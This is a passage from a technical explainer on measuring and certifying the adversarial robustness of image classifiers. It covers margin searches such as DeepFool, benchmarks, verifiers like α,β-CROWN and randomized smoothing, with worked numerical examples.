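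With more than two classes, the margin is the smallest of these ratios over all rivals. The rivals' flat boundaries together enclose the region of the predicted class, and the margin is the distance to the nearest one. The nearest boundary may not be the runner-up's, because distance is the score gap divided by how fast the gap can close. If the runner-up trails by 1 and its weight difference has norm 5, its boundary is 0.2 away, while a third class that trails by 2 with a weight difference of norm 20 has its boundary only 0.1 away.

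The formula also gives the margin for the earlier stripe task, which a linear classifier can solve by using a tiny constant a in every pixel. For an image with d pixels, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard calculate an ℓ2 margin of a√d, which is 0.032 for 1,024 pixels and a constant of 0.001. They also prove that no other linear classifier with a perfect score on this task has a larger average margin, so better training would not increase the margin without a more flexible kind of classifier.

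### Why deep networks are harder

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. Their basic unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The whole network behaves like a linear classifier until a unit switches between these two states, which changes the weights in the formula. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of states, and the nearest change of label could lie in any of the pieces they define.

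Many combinations never occur, and good software can rule out many others without examining them one by one. Still, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the exact problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) says that complete methods, which always reach an answer if given enough time, need computation that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Researchers therefore usually search for a small change that alters the label and accept that a smaller one may exist.

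### How a search approaches the boundary

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in *DeepFool* (2015), applies the linear formula repeatedly. At the current image it computes the score gap to each rival class and the gradient of that gap, which shows how fast the gap changes with each pixel value. It then treats the network as if it were linear with those slopes, picks the rival whose boundary appears nearest, and moves straight to where that boundary should be:

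step = −gap × gradient / ‖gradient‖₂²

Because the network is not linear, the image usually lands a little off the boundary, so DeepFool recomputes the gradients and steps again until the label changes. Suppose the gap is 1 and its gradient has length 5. The first step has length 0.2. If a gap of 0.3 remains and the gradient now has length 6, the next step has length 0.05. If that step changes the label, the margin is at most 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25.

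Brau and colleagues report that DeepFool typically needs about three steps. Each step requires roughly two passes through the network per class, so a ten-class problem takes about 60 passes and a thousand-class problem about 6,000. In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues used DeepFool to measure the robustness of two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The average ℓ2 change that altered their labels was about a hundredth of the typical ℓ2 length of a photograph.

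FAB, the search presented in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also steps towards a linear estimate of the boundary. It keeps pixel values within their valid range and biases its steps towards the original image. After crossing the boundary, it moves back towards the original and searches for a closer crossing, whereas DeepFool stops at the first one.

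DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that alters the label, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls it a heuristic for that reason. The slopes at the starting image describe only its immediate surroundings, and the nearest boundary may lie in a direction in which the gap between the label scores closes slowly at first.

Brau and colleagues estimate the distance by following a straight line from the image, along the gradient, to the point where the scores tie. Near a smooth boundary, the line meets the boundary almost at a right angle, so its length is close to the true distance. They prove a limit on the error for images within a certain distance of the boundary, a distance that depends on how sharply the boundary curves. Strong attacks found no label-changing perturbation smaller than the resulting lower limits. But the researchers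 had to estimate from experiments how close an image must be for the proof to apply, so the guarantee for a real network depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

### A weak search flatters the prediction

If a change to an image alters its label, the margin is no larger than that change. Any distance a search finds is therefore an upper bound on the margin, so a worse search makes the prediction look more robust.

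Bastani and colleagues showed how large the error can be by comparing three search methods on LeNet, a small network that labels 99.08% of MNIST test digits correctly, with a threshold of 20/255. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves every pixel by the full allowed amount at once, found a label-changing alteration for one test digit out of 10,000. The optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues found one for 1.32% of digits. Bastani and colleagues' own search, which takes about 1.5 seconds per digit, found one for 7.15%. It looks only within the linear piece that contains the original image, where a standard linear programme solver can find the exact minimum, and it considers only the class with the second-highest score. Both shortcuts can only overestimate the distance, so the true share is at least 7.15%.

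They then retrained LeNet on the altered digits that each search had found, and measured every version with both searches.

| LeNet, two rounds of retraining on | Accuracy | Fragile by Szegedy and colleagues' search | Fragile by Bastani and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (original network) | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| digits from Szegedy and colleagues' search | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
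| digits from Bastani and colleagues' search | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The network in the middle row improved by a quarter when measured with the search that supplied its training digits, but hardly improved when measured with the stronger search. It had learned to resist the first search, but most of its errors remained.

Their own search probably also greatly overestimated robustness. On a CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% accuracy, it found 61.5% of images to be fragile at 20/255, with an average distance of 2.82 steps, and left 38.5% apparently stable under changes of up to 20 steps. Later searches overturn practically every correct prediction of ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8 steps. Those results come from different networks, but this one had no special protection either, so most of the apparently stable images were very likely fragile too.

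### Which searches come closest

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 searches on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet ones, allowing each search at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. The true margins of such networks are unknown, so for each image they used the smallest change any search had found instead. A search scores 100% if it always matches that smallest change and loses points according to how much larger its own changes are, over the whole range of budgets.

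No search reached 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best reached 97.6% in the ℓ∞ norm and 92.9% in ℓ2. DeepFool was among the worst, with 46.8% in ℓ∞ and between 32% and 41% in ℓ2, depending on the software library. This is partly because it stops at the first crossing. Its better ℓ2 version used about a quarter as many passes as the leading searches and took less than a tenth of the time. DeepFool is still useful for getting a rough figure quickly, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a particular image is robust. FAB did not make the top five in either norm on either dataset, although its paper had reported better average results than rival searches had. Cinà and colleagues note that one implementation of FAB calculates two gradients separately where one would do, which uses up the allowance of passes sooner.

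The software mattered almost as much as the method. APGD, a search that adjusts its own step size, scored 97% for ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm in one library and 39.1% in the original code, which used a different loss function. For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and a third version about 26%, because the third version restarted five times by default and ran out of passes before testing smaller budgets. Two reported distances for the same image, the same network and nominally the same search can therefore differ widely. The benchmark's 100% is the best result among known searches, so the true margins may be smaller still.

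### Bounding the margin from both sides

Searches give only an upper bound on the margin, so a lower bound requires a second method. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tried to find both bounds for 500 CIFAR-10 images. For the upper bound, they ran two searches on each image and kept the smaller change. One search takes very small steps, 0.0003 in the ℓ∞ norm, and stops as soon as the label changes. Which method they used for the other search depended on the norm.

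The lower limit came from CLEVER, a method that resembles the linear formula. If the score gap is 1 and its slope is nowhere steeper than 5 near the image, no change shorter than 0.2 can close the gap. CLEVER estimates the steepest slope by sampling random points around the image and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest slopes it finds. The resulting limit is not guaranteed, and it is wrong whenever it exceeds the size of a change that a search has already found to alter the label.

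| Training (ℓ2 norm) | Average distance found by searches | Average CLEVER estimate | Images with a lower limit proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| With randomly altered images | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarial | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |

These shares count only the errors that the searches exposed, so the true shares may be higher. The ℓ∞ results were worse for the network trained on randomly altered images. CLEVER was wrong for 54% of images, and its average lower limit of 0.0128 was above the average upper limit of 0.0102. Siedel and colleagues suspect that this training made the network look smooth at randomly chosen points while leaving steep slopes elsewhere. More samples help, but the most thorough setting, which produced the figures in the table, took 19 to 32 hours for the 500 images. Siedel and colleagues conclude that a reliable lower limit requires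 a method with a proof.

The upper limits still revealed a difference between two networks with similar robust accuracy at 8/255: 0% for the ordinary network and 1.4% for the one trained on randomly altered images. The average ℓ∞ distance was 0.0052 for the ordinary network and 0.0102 for the other, or about 1.3 and 2.6 steps out of 255. Both averages are far below the standard budget of 8 steps, but the second network tolerates about twice as much change as the first.

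### Critical ε: measuring the margin with a verifier

In 2025 Bosman, Berger and colleagues replaced the uncertain lower limit with a proved one in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They objected to reporting robust accuracy at one fixed budget for three reasons. Somebody has to choose the budget in advance, possibly without knowing how much change is acceptable. The result does not show how much change each input tolerates. And two networks with similar robust accuracy can differ greatly in how far beyond the budget their predictions hold.

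Bosman and colleagues measured a critical ε for each image, the largest ℓ∞ change under which the prediction provably stays correct. They included only images that the network had labelled correctly, and for those the critical ε is the input margin. They used a complete verifier, a program that takes an image and a budget for the change. If it runs to the end, it either proves that no change within that budget alters the label or produces one that does.

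A verifier gives only a yes or no for one budget, so finding the critical ε takes a series of queries. Bosman and colleagues used 200 possible budgets, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and a method called k-binary search, which runs k queries at once. With k = 2, it first tests budgets about one third and two thirds of the way along the range. If the verifier finds a label-changing alteration at the smaller budget, the prediction must also fail at the larger one, so the search cancels that query. If the verifier proves the prediction stable at the larger budget, the query at the smaller one is unnecessary. The search then repeats on the remaining range. When the prediction is stable at 0.003 and fails at 0.005, the critical ε lies between them, and the researchers record the cautious value, 0.003.

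Running queries in parallel helps because nobody can predict how long one will take, and some do not finish within the one-hour limit. Finding the answer for an image took an average of 1.9 hours with two parallel queries, compared with 2.7 hours with one query at a time. Eight parallel queries cut this to 1.2 hours but used more than twice as much total processor time as two. All settings gave the same values.

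They applied this to 12 small MNIST networks without adversarial training, using the first 100 training digits and the first 100 test digits. That gave 2,301 pairs of a network and a digit it labelled correctly, and the verifier hit a time or memory limit at a decisive point in only 2.6% of them.

Critical ε varied enormously between images, even within one network. For the network with the highest average on test digits, 0.068 or about 17 steps out of 255, the least robust test digit had a value of only 0.003, less than one step. The budget could also reverse the order of two networks. On training digits, this network had a robust accuracy of 93% at a budget of 0.012, where another had 100%. At 0.04 it led by 66% to 49%. (These percentages leave out digits that the networks mislabelled from the start.)

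For 11 of the 12 networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve and the values themselves are mostly small with a long tail of large ones. If that shape held generally, a developer could measure about a hundred images and estimate what share of new ones would fall below any given ε. The evidence for it is modest. A statistical test failed to reject the log-normal shape, but that is a fairly easy result to get with a hundred values. When Bosman and colleagues took 400 other training digits for five of the networks, the same test no longer supported the shape, which they attributed to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values. Most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks they examined did not fit it either. A distribution also gives only the odds for a new image, so the image's own critical ε still has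 to be measured.

The margins of training and test digits did not differ significantly for any of the 12 networks. This is a little surprising, since training can push the boundary away from the training digits but does not use the test digits. The average margin was lower on test digits for ten networks, by at most about 11%, and equal for the other two, which hints at a small effect. However, all the networks were given the same digits, so the test digits may just have been slightly harder. For practical purposes, a network's margins on training images seem to be a fair guide to its margins on new ones.

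### How far a margin carries over to another network

If robustness depended mainly on the image, one could measure it once on a small, convenient network and reuse the result for other networks. To test this, Bosman and colleagues ranked the digits by critical ε on each network and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the digits have the same order on two networks, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

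| | Lowest pair | Average | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training digits | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Test digits | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

Some digits tend to be fragile on every network, but a digit's rank on one network poorly predicts its rank on another, with an average correlation of 0.39 on test digits. Networks with similar designs usually agreed more. Networks that agreed on training digits did not always agree on new ones, and one pair had a correlation of 0.74 on training digits but only 0.27 on test digits. The networks also differed in which wrong label they gave after a digit crossed the boundary. Even networks with identical designs may disagree, since *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports very large differences in proved robustness between networks trained from different random seeds. A margin therefore describes an image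 together with one particular trained network, and it has to be measured again if the network is retrained.

### Where the measurement becomes too expensive

Adversarial training enlarges the margins and makes them harder to measure. For one of the MNIST networks, it raised the average critical ε on test digits from 0.073 to 0.223 with a one-step attack in training and to 0.290 with a many-step attack. The many-step version also cut accuracy from 94% to 78%. The gains extended to all the digits measured, including those already robust. For another MNIST network, adversarial training increased the number of queries that timed out roughly sixtyfold.

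On CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs, Bosman and colleagues switched to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that runs on graphics processors, and again allowed an hour per query. The CIFAR-10 networks were far smaller than those at the top of RobustBench, with accuracies between 37% and 88%. The verifier still could not complete any query for 19% to 30% of images on the ordinary networks and for 47% to 62% on the adversarially trained ones. Mainly because so many images were unsolved, Bosman and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 networks out of the rest of their analysis. They chose not to add images selected for being easy to verify, since that could have biased the results.

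For traffic signs, the verifier gave at least a partial answer for nearly every image, but the answer was often imprecise. On one adversarially trained network with 79% accuracy, the verifier ran into time or memory limits on every image. The average gap between the largest change proved harmless and the smallest change known to alter the label was 0.048, or about 12 steps out of 255, which is wider than the 8/255 budget that benchmarks normally use.

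## Proving that one prediction cannot change within a radius

A failed search for a label-changing alteration does not settle whether a prediction is stable. That takes a proof that no such alteration exists, which researchers call a certificate. For an image x, a norm and a radius r, it establishes that

ŷ(x + δ) = ŷ(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The certified radius r is a lower bound on the input margin, which may be much larger. A wrong prediction can also have a certificate.

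A certificate for one norm also implies a weaker certificate for another. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, a certificate for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 also covers every ℓ∞ change up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to the same number, about 0.031, because a larger change could fall entirely on one colour value and exceed the limit there.

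### Carrying a box through the network

An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value to a range, and together these ranges form a box that contains every allowed image. Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to get a certificate, passes the whole box through the network layer by layer.

At a weighted sum, the method finds the lowest possible result by taking the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the highest result. At a ReLU, it replaces any negative bound with zero. The last layer yields a range for each class's score, and the method accepts the prediction if the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score.

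A network with two pixels and two classes is small enough to work through by hand:

score of A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

score of B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The image (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, so its label is A. The ranges at two ℓ∞ radii are as follows.

| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| x₂ | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.50 to 1.50 |
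| x₁ − x₂ | 0.00 to 0.40 | −0.30 to 0.70 |
| Score of A | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.50 to 1.50 |
| Score of B | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.70 |
| Result | proved | not proved |

At radius 0.1, A's lowest possible score, 0.80, is above B's highest, 0.40, so no allowed change can alter the label. At radius 0.25, A's score could be as low as 0.50 and B's as high as 0.70, so the method gives no certificate. The prediction is still stable at that radius, because B's score can equal A's only if x₂ falls to zero, which makes the true margin 0.4.

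The method fails because it does not track which inputs produce each bound. A's score is lowest when x₁ is 0.35 and B's is highest when x₁ is 0.85, but no single image has both values. In a deep network, this kind of looseness in the bounds builds up from layer to layer.

### Bounds made of straight lines

A tighter method keeps each bound as a formula in the pixel values and fills in the numbers only at the end. Weighted sums cause no difficulty, but a ReLU has a bend at zero, so the method encloses it between straight lines. In the example at radius 0.25, the input to B's ReLU, z = x₁ − x₂, runs from −0.3 to 0.7. Over that range ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.7z + 0.21, which joins the two ends of the curve. The input to A's ReLU is always positive, so that unit passes it on unchanged. The gap between the scores is therefore at least

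(x₁ + x₂) − 0.7(x₁ − x₂) − 0.21 = 0.3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 0.21

This lower bound is smallest at x₁ = 0.35 and x₂ = 0.15, where it equals 0.15. Because that is above zero, the prediction is now certified within a radius of 0.25. The true smallest gap is 0.30, and interval propagation gave a lower bound of −0.20.

CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) compared it with intervals on 30 questions about the robustness of MNIST networks. Intervals proved robustness for none of the 30, and CROWN proved it for six. A stronger version called α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of some of the lines to get the best bound, proved it for 13 when they ran it in an outside program. Some of the remaining 17 predictions may be fragile, but these methods can't identify which.

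### Complete verifiers and branch and bound

Interval propagation and CROWN are incomplete verifiers. If they accept a prediction, it is stable, but if they don't, it may be stable or fragile. Complete verifiers determine which it is if they run to the end, and many use a procedure called branch and bound.

In the example, the only unit whose behaviour is uncertain at radius 0.25 is B's ReLU, whose input may be positive or negative. A verifier can treat the two possibilities separately:

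- If x₁ ≥ x₂, B's score is x₁ − x₂, so the gap is 2x₂, which is at least 0.30.
- If x₁ < x₂, B's score is 0, so the gap is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.50.

Both cases are linear, so their bounds are exact, and the first case gives the true smallest gap. In a larger network, the verifier picks one uncertain unit, splits the problem in two and computes bounds for each half. It drops any half in which the bounds already prove that the label cannot change, and splits the others again. It stops when no cases remain or when it finds an image with a different label. Each further split can double the number of cases, so whether the search ends in seconds or never ends depends largely on how tight the bounds are, because tight bounds let the verifier drop large parts of the problem early.

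*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools in the field's annual competition, from which one can measure how much splitting adds. One of them, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal entry that searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, 139 of the 186 properties are true. SuperSimple proved 54 of those 139. Three tools that also split the problem proved all 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, with a limit of about two minutes per property.

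### The size of network a verifier can handle

α,β-CROWN, the complete verifier that Bosman and colleagues used to measure critical ε on photographs, won the 2026 competition. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Many of the questions concern control systems, databases or text. The winner's results on three sets of image classifiers, with ACAS Xu for comparison, were as follows.

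| Benchmark | Network size | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 parameters | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging Certified Training (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet) | CNN-7, a convolutional design | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

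Verifiers can now prove that predictions are robust for image networks with a few million parameters, though the developers of the CIFAR-100 networks used CROWN during training, which makes the bounds tighter. The shares in the table don't carry over to ordinary images, because the organisers removed every CIFAR-100 image whose prediction plain CROWN could prove robust, and the last set deliberately includes 18 questions that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to answer in 1,000 seconds.

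The benchmarks also include larger networks, such as VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the 18 questions about VGG-16 allow only a single pixel to change. A network's inclusion does not mean that any tool has verified it under changes to the whole image. One benchmark covers transformers, which have a more complicated design, on CIFAR-10 photographs. These transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 60%, and the budget is only 1/255.

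The last row of the table better shows what a developer can expect, because α,β-CROWN ran on all 10,000 test images for each network, again with 1,000 seconds per image.

| CIFAR-10 network and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy | Correct and proved stable | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
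| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the wider network has higher accuracy but lower certified accuracy, and the verifier could not decide one image in seven. If the wider network's predictions on those images were all correct and stable, its robust accuracy would be 74.61%, so the table does not establish which network is more robust.

The verifier settled almost every image at 8/255, so the low figures reflect the networks' actual robustness. Their true robust accuracy can't exceed about 37%. The top network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the same budget, but that figure is based on attacks failing to change predictions, not on proof. To get proofs for particular images at this budget, developers currently have to accept a network that is much less accurate and, very probably, much less robust.

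### Checking the verifiers

A verifier is a large program and may contain mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. For most questions, however, the organisers don't know the answer in advance, so they can detect a false claim of robustness only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks whose construction guarantees their robustness, then tested whether verifiers could prove it. Their collection, VeriStress-GT, has 225 such cases of nine kinds, including convolutional networks and the attention layers used in transformers.

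One kind of test case is hard for verifiers that bound each unit separately. Two ReLU units receive 1 + t and 1 − t, where t depends on the image and ranges, for example, from −3 to 3. Their inputs always add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1. The score of the predicted class is the smallest of these larger values over many pairs, and every other class scores 0, so the label can never change. But each unit can output 0 for some values of t, so a verifier that ignores the link between them must allow for both outputting 0 at once. The verifier PyRAT proved all 14 cases of this kind, while α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

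Another kind starts by calculating the margin exactly. Troxell and colleagues wrote a small network as a set of linear equations with one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, and used a solver to find the smallest change that alters the label. They then set the maximum allowed change just below that size, in some cases at 99.9% of it or more.

With ten minutes per case, five leading verifiers gave these results on the whole collection.

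| Verifier | Proved robust | False counterexample | No answer | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false counterexamples to numerical tolerances. When the perturbation budget ends very close to the decision boundary, small rounding differences can put an image on the wrong side of it. A false counterexample makes a stable prediction look fragile, which is a fairly harmless error for a cautious user.

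Certifying a fragile prediction as robust is more serious than the opposite mistake. In a separate test, the budget was set slightly above the exact margin, so the predictions were certainly fragile, yet one popular verifier reported some of them as robust. An attack succeeds if any rival class overtakes the predicted one, but the verifier checked the rival classes one at a time and returned only the last result, so it could miss an attack that had succeeded in an earlier check. The developers have since corrected the fault.

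For 22 of the collection's 225 cases, in which the network is a polynomial, the evidence of robustness is that a numerical search from 50 starting points found no boundary inside the box. This is weaker evidence than the proofs for the other 203. All the tests ran on ordinary processors, without the graphics processors that several of these tools use to gain speed. Because the networks are artificial, the share of cases that a verifier proves here is a poor guide to how well it would do on a trained classifier.

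Testing a verifier on known cases can reveal faults, but it can't rule them out. George and colleagues instead have a second program check each certificate. Their system, TorchLean, works inside Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An outside verifier can use any method to find bounds for each layer. A checker in Lean then works through the same network and accepts the certificate only if the bounds satisfy the required conditions. A fault in the outside verifier can therefore prevent a proof, but it can't create a false one.

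TorchLean also addresses the risk that a proof may concern a slightly different network from the one that was trained. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a common file format and load that file into a verifier. Each conversion may change a detail, such as how the network treats the edge of an image, and the certificate then holds for the changed version. TorchLean uses the same definition to run the network and to prove properties of it.

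So far, George and colleagues have shown this only on a small scale. Their main robustness example is a linear classifier for handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels. It labels 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker confirmed certificates for 318 of them at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, taking about 0.03 milliseconds each. These certificates were easy to find because a linear classifier's margin has an exact formula. On the harder MNIST questions, the 13 proofs by α-CROWN count as checked only after Lean replays them, and that replay uses ordinary fast arithmetic, whose rounding Lean's core cannot analyze. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal of the competition is for every verifier to supply a proof with its claims of robustness.

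### Randomized smoothing

All these methods analyze the network's internal computations, so they require more computation for larger networks. Bounds on how fast the scores can change require less, but tend to be very loose for large networks. Randomized smoothing needs only the labels that a network returns, so it works with a network of any size, but its certificate applies to a smoothed version of the network rather than the network itself.

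The method starts with a base classifier f and adds random Gaussian noise to the image, drawing a separate amount for every pixel value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to such noisy copies. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the second most common. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no ℓ2 change shorter than

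R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the label that g returns. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.326 for 0.99.

With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA, so the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.5 and f labels 99% of the noisy copies A, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

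The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with these figures. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The shift lowers A's share of the copies most if f has a flat boundary at right angles to it, with A on the image's side and the other label on the far side. Since 99% of the original cloud lies on A's side, this boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the image, which is a distance of 1.16. After a shift of length 1.0, the image is 0.16 short of the boundary and 63% of the copies get the label A. After a shift of 1.16 the copies split evenly, and any further shift gives the other label the majority. Because this is the worst case, A keeps its majority under any shift shorter than 1.16 for every classifier with the same pA.

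Cohen and colleagues also proved that this is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same two probabilities switches its label. Earlier guarantees for the same method gave smaller radii.

### What the samples can prove

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label. They then classify 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower limit for pA that has at most a 0.001 probability of exceeding the true pA. For pB they use 1 minus that limit. If 99,000 of the new copies get the label A, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.5 drops from 1.16 to about 1.15.

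Using 1 − pA for pB is safe, but it can make the certified radius much smaller than necessary when many classes share the remaining probability. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, while substituting 1 − pA for pB gives 0.13.

The number of samples also puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose that all 100,000 copies get the same label. The true pA might be 1, but it might also be a little lower, with the exceptions missing from the sample by luck. If pA were p, the chance of 100,000 identical answers would be p to the power 100,000. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives the lowest value that the sample cannot exclude:

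p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the radius can't exceed 3.8σ, however robust g really is. More samples raise the ceiling very slowly.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius that can be certified |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

The largest radius that can be proved is a multiple of the noise level σ, so more noise raises this limit but also hides more of the image. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network) as the base classifier, accuracy falls as the noise increases.

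| ℓ2 radius | Best σ for that radius | Accuracy of g | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These shares come from 500 test images, so they may be off by a few points. They were the first results of this strength on full-size photographs, and each certificate took 110 seconds. The radii are small for images of this size. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 can alter 1,000 of an ImageNet picture's 150,528 pixel values by 8 steps each. Changing all of them by 4 steps, the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

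### When the classifier gives no answer

Estimating a label takes far fewer samples than certifying it. For everyday use, Cohen and colleagues classify fewer noisy copies and compare the counts of the two most common labels. The procedure returns the leading label if chance would rarely produce so large a lead, and otherwise abstains. With 100 copies, two labels and a permitted error of 0.001, it returns a label only if the split is at least 67 to 33.

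On ImageNet, with σ at 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Most abstentions with 100 copies therefore came from drawing too few, and a user who gets no answer can draw more.

An attacker can also cause abstentions inside the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that a change shorter than R won't give another label the majority, so g's label stays the same. But a change only slightly shorter than R can bring the counts so close together that the procedure, which takes a limited number of samples, usually abstains.

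The certificate applies to g, not to the base classifier f. f might label the clean image differently from g, or switch its label after a tiny change to the image, even when g has a large certified radius. The noisy copies that determine pA are far from the original image. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has an ℓ2 length of about 194, well over a hundred times the radius of 1.16 in the worked example. Ordinary networks are not trained on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on them. f and g are the same only for a two-class linear classifier, where the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. In every other case, a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g and run the network on many noisy copies for each prediction.

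## The gap between the top two scores as a stand-in for distance

Searches, verifiers and randomized smoothing all take far more computation than the prediction they assess. A much cheaper figure is available as soon as the network has labelled an image. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest:

m(x) = f_ŷ(x) − the highest fₖ(x) among the other classes k

The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, so an image with logits of 4, 2 and 0 has a margin of 2. Computing it takes only one subtraction after the pass through the network that produces the label. An image with a margin of zero lies on the decision boundary because its top two classes tie, but a large margin does not guarantee that an image lies far from the boundary.

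A larger logit margin doesn't by itself mean that an image is further from a boundary. Suppose a developer doubles every weight and constant in the network's last layer. The same image now has logits of 8, 4 and 0, so its logit margin doubles to 4, and its top softmax probability rises from 0.867 to 0.982. But every possible image still gets the same top class as before, so the boundaries and each image's distance from them are unchanged. To judge whether a logit margin of 4 is large, one has to know how fast this network's logits change as the image changes.

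### Dividing by the network's sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant L of a network limits that speed. It is the smallest number for which

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

holds for every image x and every change δ. If L is 10, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 to the image moves the list of logits by at most 1.

The label can change only if the gap between the top two logits closes. It closes fastest when the top logit falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. If each moves by 1, the gap shrinks by 2 while the list of logits moves by √(1² + 1²) = √2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 for every unit that the list moves. Classes further behind have more to make up. Combining the two limits gives

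input margin ≥ m(x) / (√2 · L)

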